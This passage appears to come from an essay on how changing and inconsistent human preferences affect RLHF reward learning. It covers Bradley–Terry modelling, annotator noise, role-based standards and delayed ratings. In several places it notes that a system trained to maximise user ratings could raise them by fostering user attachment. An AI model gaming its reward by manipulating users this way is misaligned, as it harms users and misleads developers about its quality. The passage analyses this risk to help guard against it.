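Developers could reasonably decide that all this is too elaborate. Suppose users pick a warm reply over a plain one 75% of the time. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives the warm reply a lead of 1.1 points, which fairly describes a weak preference. The formula predicts what users will choose under similar conditions, whether they have a settled taste or decide according to their mood.

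The formula can also account for changes in preference. If users pick the warm reply 75% of the time on the first day and 50% after a month, a model that includes length of use will score that reply 1.1 points above the alternative for new users and equal to it for experienced ones. A model that pools equal numbers of both will fit the average rate of 62.5% and score the warm reply 0.5 points higher for everybody, which is too low for new users and too high for experienced ones.

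Ghafouri and colleagues accept that developers could extend the formula with terms for particular annotators or items, but object that different kinds of answer need different treatment. An annotator who always picks the reply on the left will choose the warm one 75% of the time if it appears there 75% of the time. Developers should discard those answers, whereas an answer that depends on the annotator's mood still carries some information. A flexible enough model could represent both cases, but only if someone had shuffled the order of the replies and repeated some questions. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether those checks are worth doing.

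Even a perfect forecast of users' choices would not solve the earlier problem. Developers would learn from it that attached users rate everything higher, but a system trained to maximise ratings could still raise them by making users more attached.

### Standards in place of preferences

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that preferences are the wrong target for a general-purpose assistant. People form preferences from their values and reasons, so a preference is only evidence of what matters to them. If preferences changed only because people learned things, developers could aim for informed preferences, for instance by discounting a high first-day rating that depended on the belief that the assistant had feelings. But people also change through drift, deliberate effort or an addictive environment, and their later preferences may be no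 better informed than their earlier ones. For example, a user may come to enjoy an assistant's plain manner without having corrected a mistake.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an assistant should instead meet the standards of its role, as we expect of a good human assistant. It should admit uncertainty about what the user wants and help with hard choices without pretending to know the best option. It should also let the user's values develop without manipulating them. Within these limits, it would still learn each user's preferences. The standards might let users choose how friendly the assistant is but forbid it from claiming to have feelings or discouraging users from seeing friends. In the numerical example, a rule against fostering attachment would exclude the 185-point policy regardless of its score.

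They concede that learning a reward from preferences is reasonable for narrow tasks, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people can easily trade one quality off against another. They add that RLHF annotators often judge whether a reply is helpful or harmless rather than say what they would personally enjoy. Much of the existing data would therefore still be useful as evidence of whether replies meet a standard.

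People's general standards may be steadier than their particular choices, as they seemed to be for the returning PRISM participants, but exposure could shift the standards too. After a month in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants with warm chatbots saw them as relatively more like a friend than a tool. People who think of an assistant as a friend may be more willing to let it talk about its feelings. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone affected to negotiate the standards, and would allow different systems to follow different ones. This makes one group's habits less likely to determine the standards, but the people negotiating would still have to settle cases like Diana's, in which an app's nudges to exercise may serve her values or violate her clear request to be left alone.

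### Matching remedies to causes

Developers can choose better among these preferences if they know why people's answers changed. More labels will help if the cause is noise, but answers from people with no preference are harder to deal with. Ghafouri and colleagues found that annotators' demographics, politics, psychological traits and behaviour barely predicted who would be inconsistent, and they leave open whether removing inconsistent answers produces a better reward model.

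*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF (2025)* takes the different approach of influencing people so that their expressed preferences fit the formula that training assumes. This could make the labels easier to learn from, but a better fit would not show that people had those preferences before anyone influenced them.

To reduce bias from suggestions, annotators can record their own judgment before they see the model's. The suggestion then can't affect that answer, but earlier ones still can, as they did in Glickman and Sharot's face experiment. Some annotators should therefore never see suggestions. Others could see evidence without a verdict, which helped the fact-checkers without misleading them.

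Neither of these remedies can give people a goal if they don't have one. People who haven't worked out what they want need to see outputs varied enough that their criteria don't merely describe a few of them, and then grade the early ones again. Deciding what the output is for may also help, since that can change which reply people choose. Zaller and Feldman's surveys suggest that only asking people to think harder may not be enough.

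Delayed ratings are the natural way to correct for short-lived appeal. The trial of warm chatbots suggests that developers need them more for some qualities than for others. A first-day rating may be adequate for comparing how helpful two chatbot styles are, but it may be misleading about which style people will enjoy over time.

But a delayed rating has the same weakness as the final reward, because a system trained to maximise it can score higher by making users attached to it. Developers could reduce this risk by using delayed ratings only to choose between finished versions, not to train them. They could also have each user spend a month with the warm assistant and a month with the plain one, in random order, then ask the user to choose between them after a few weeks of using neither.
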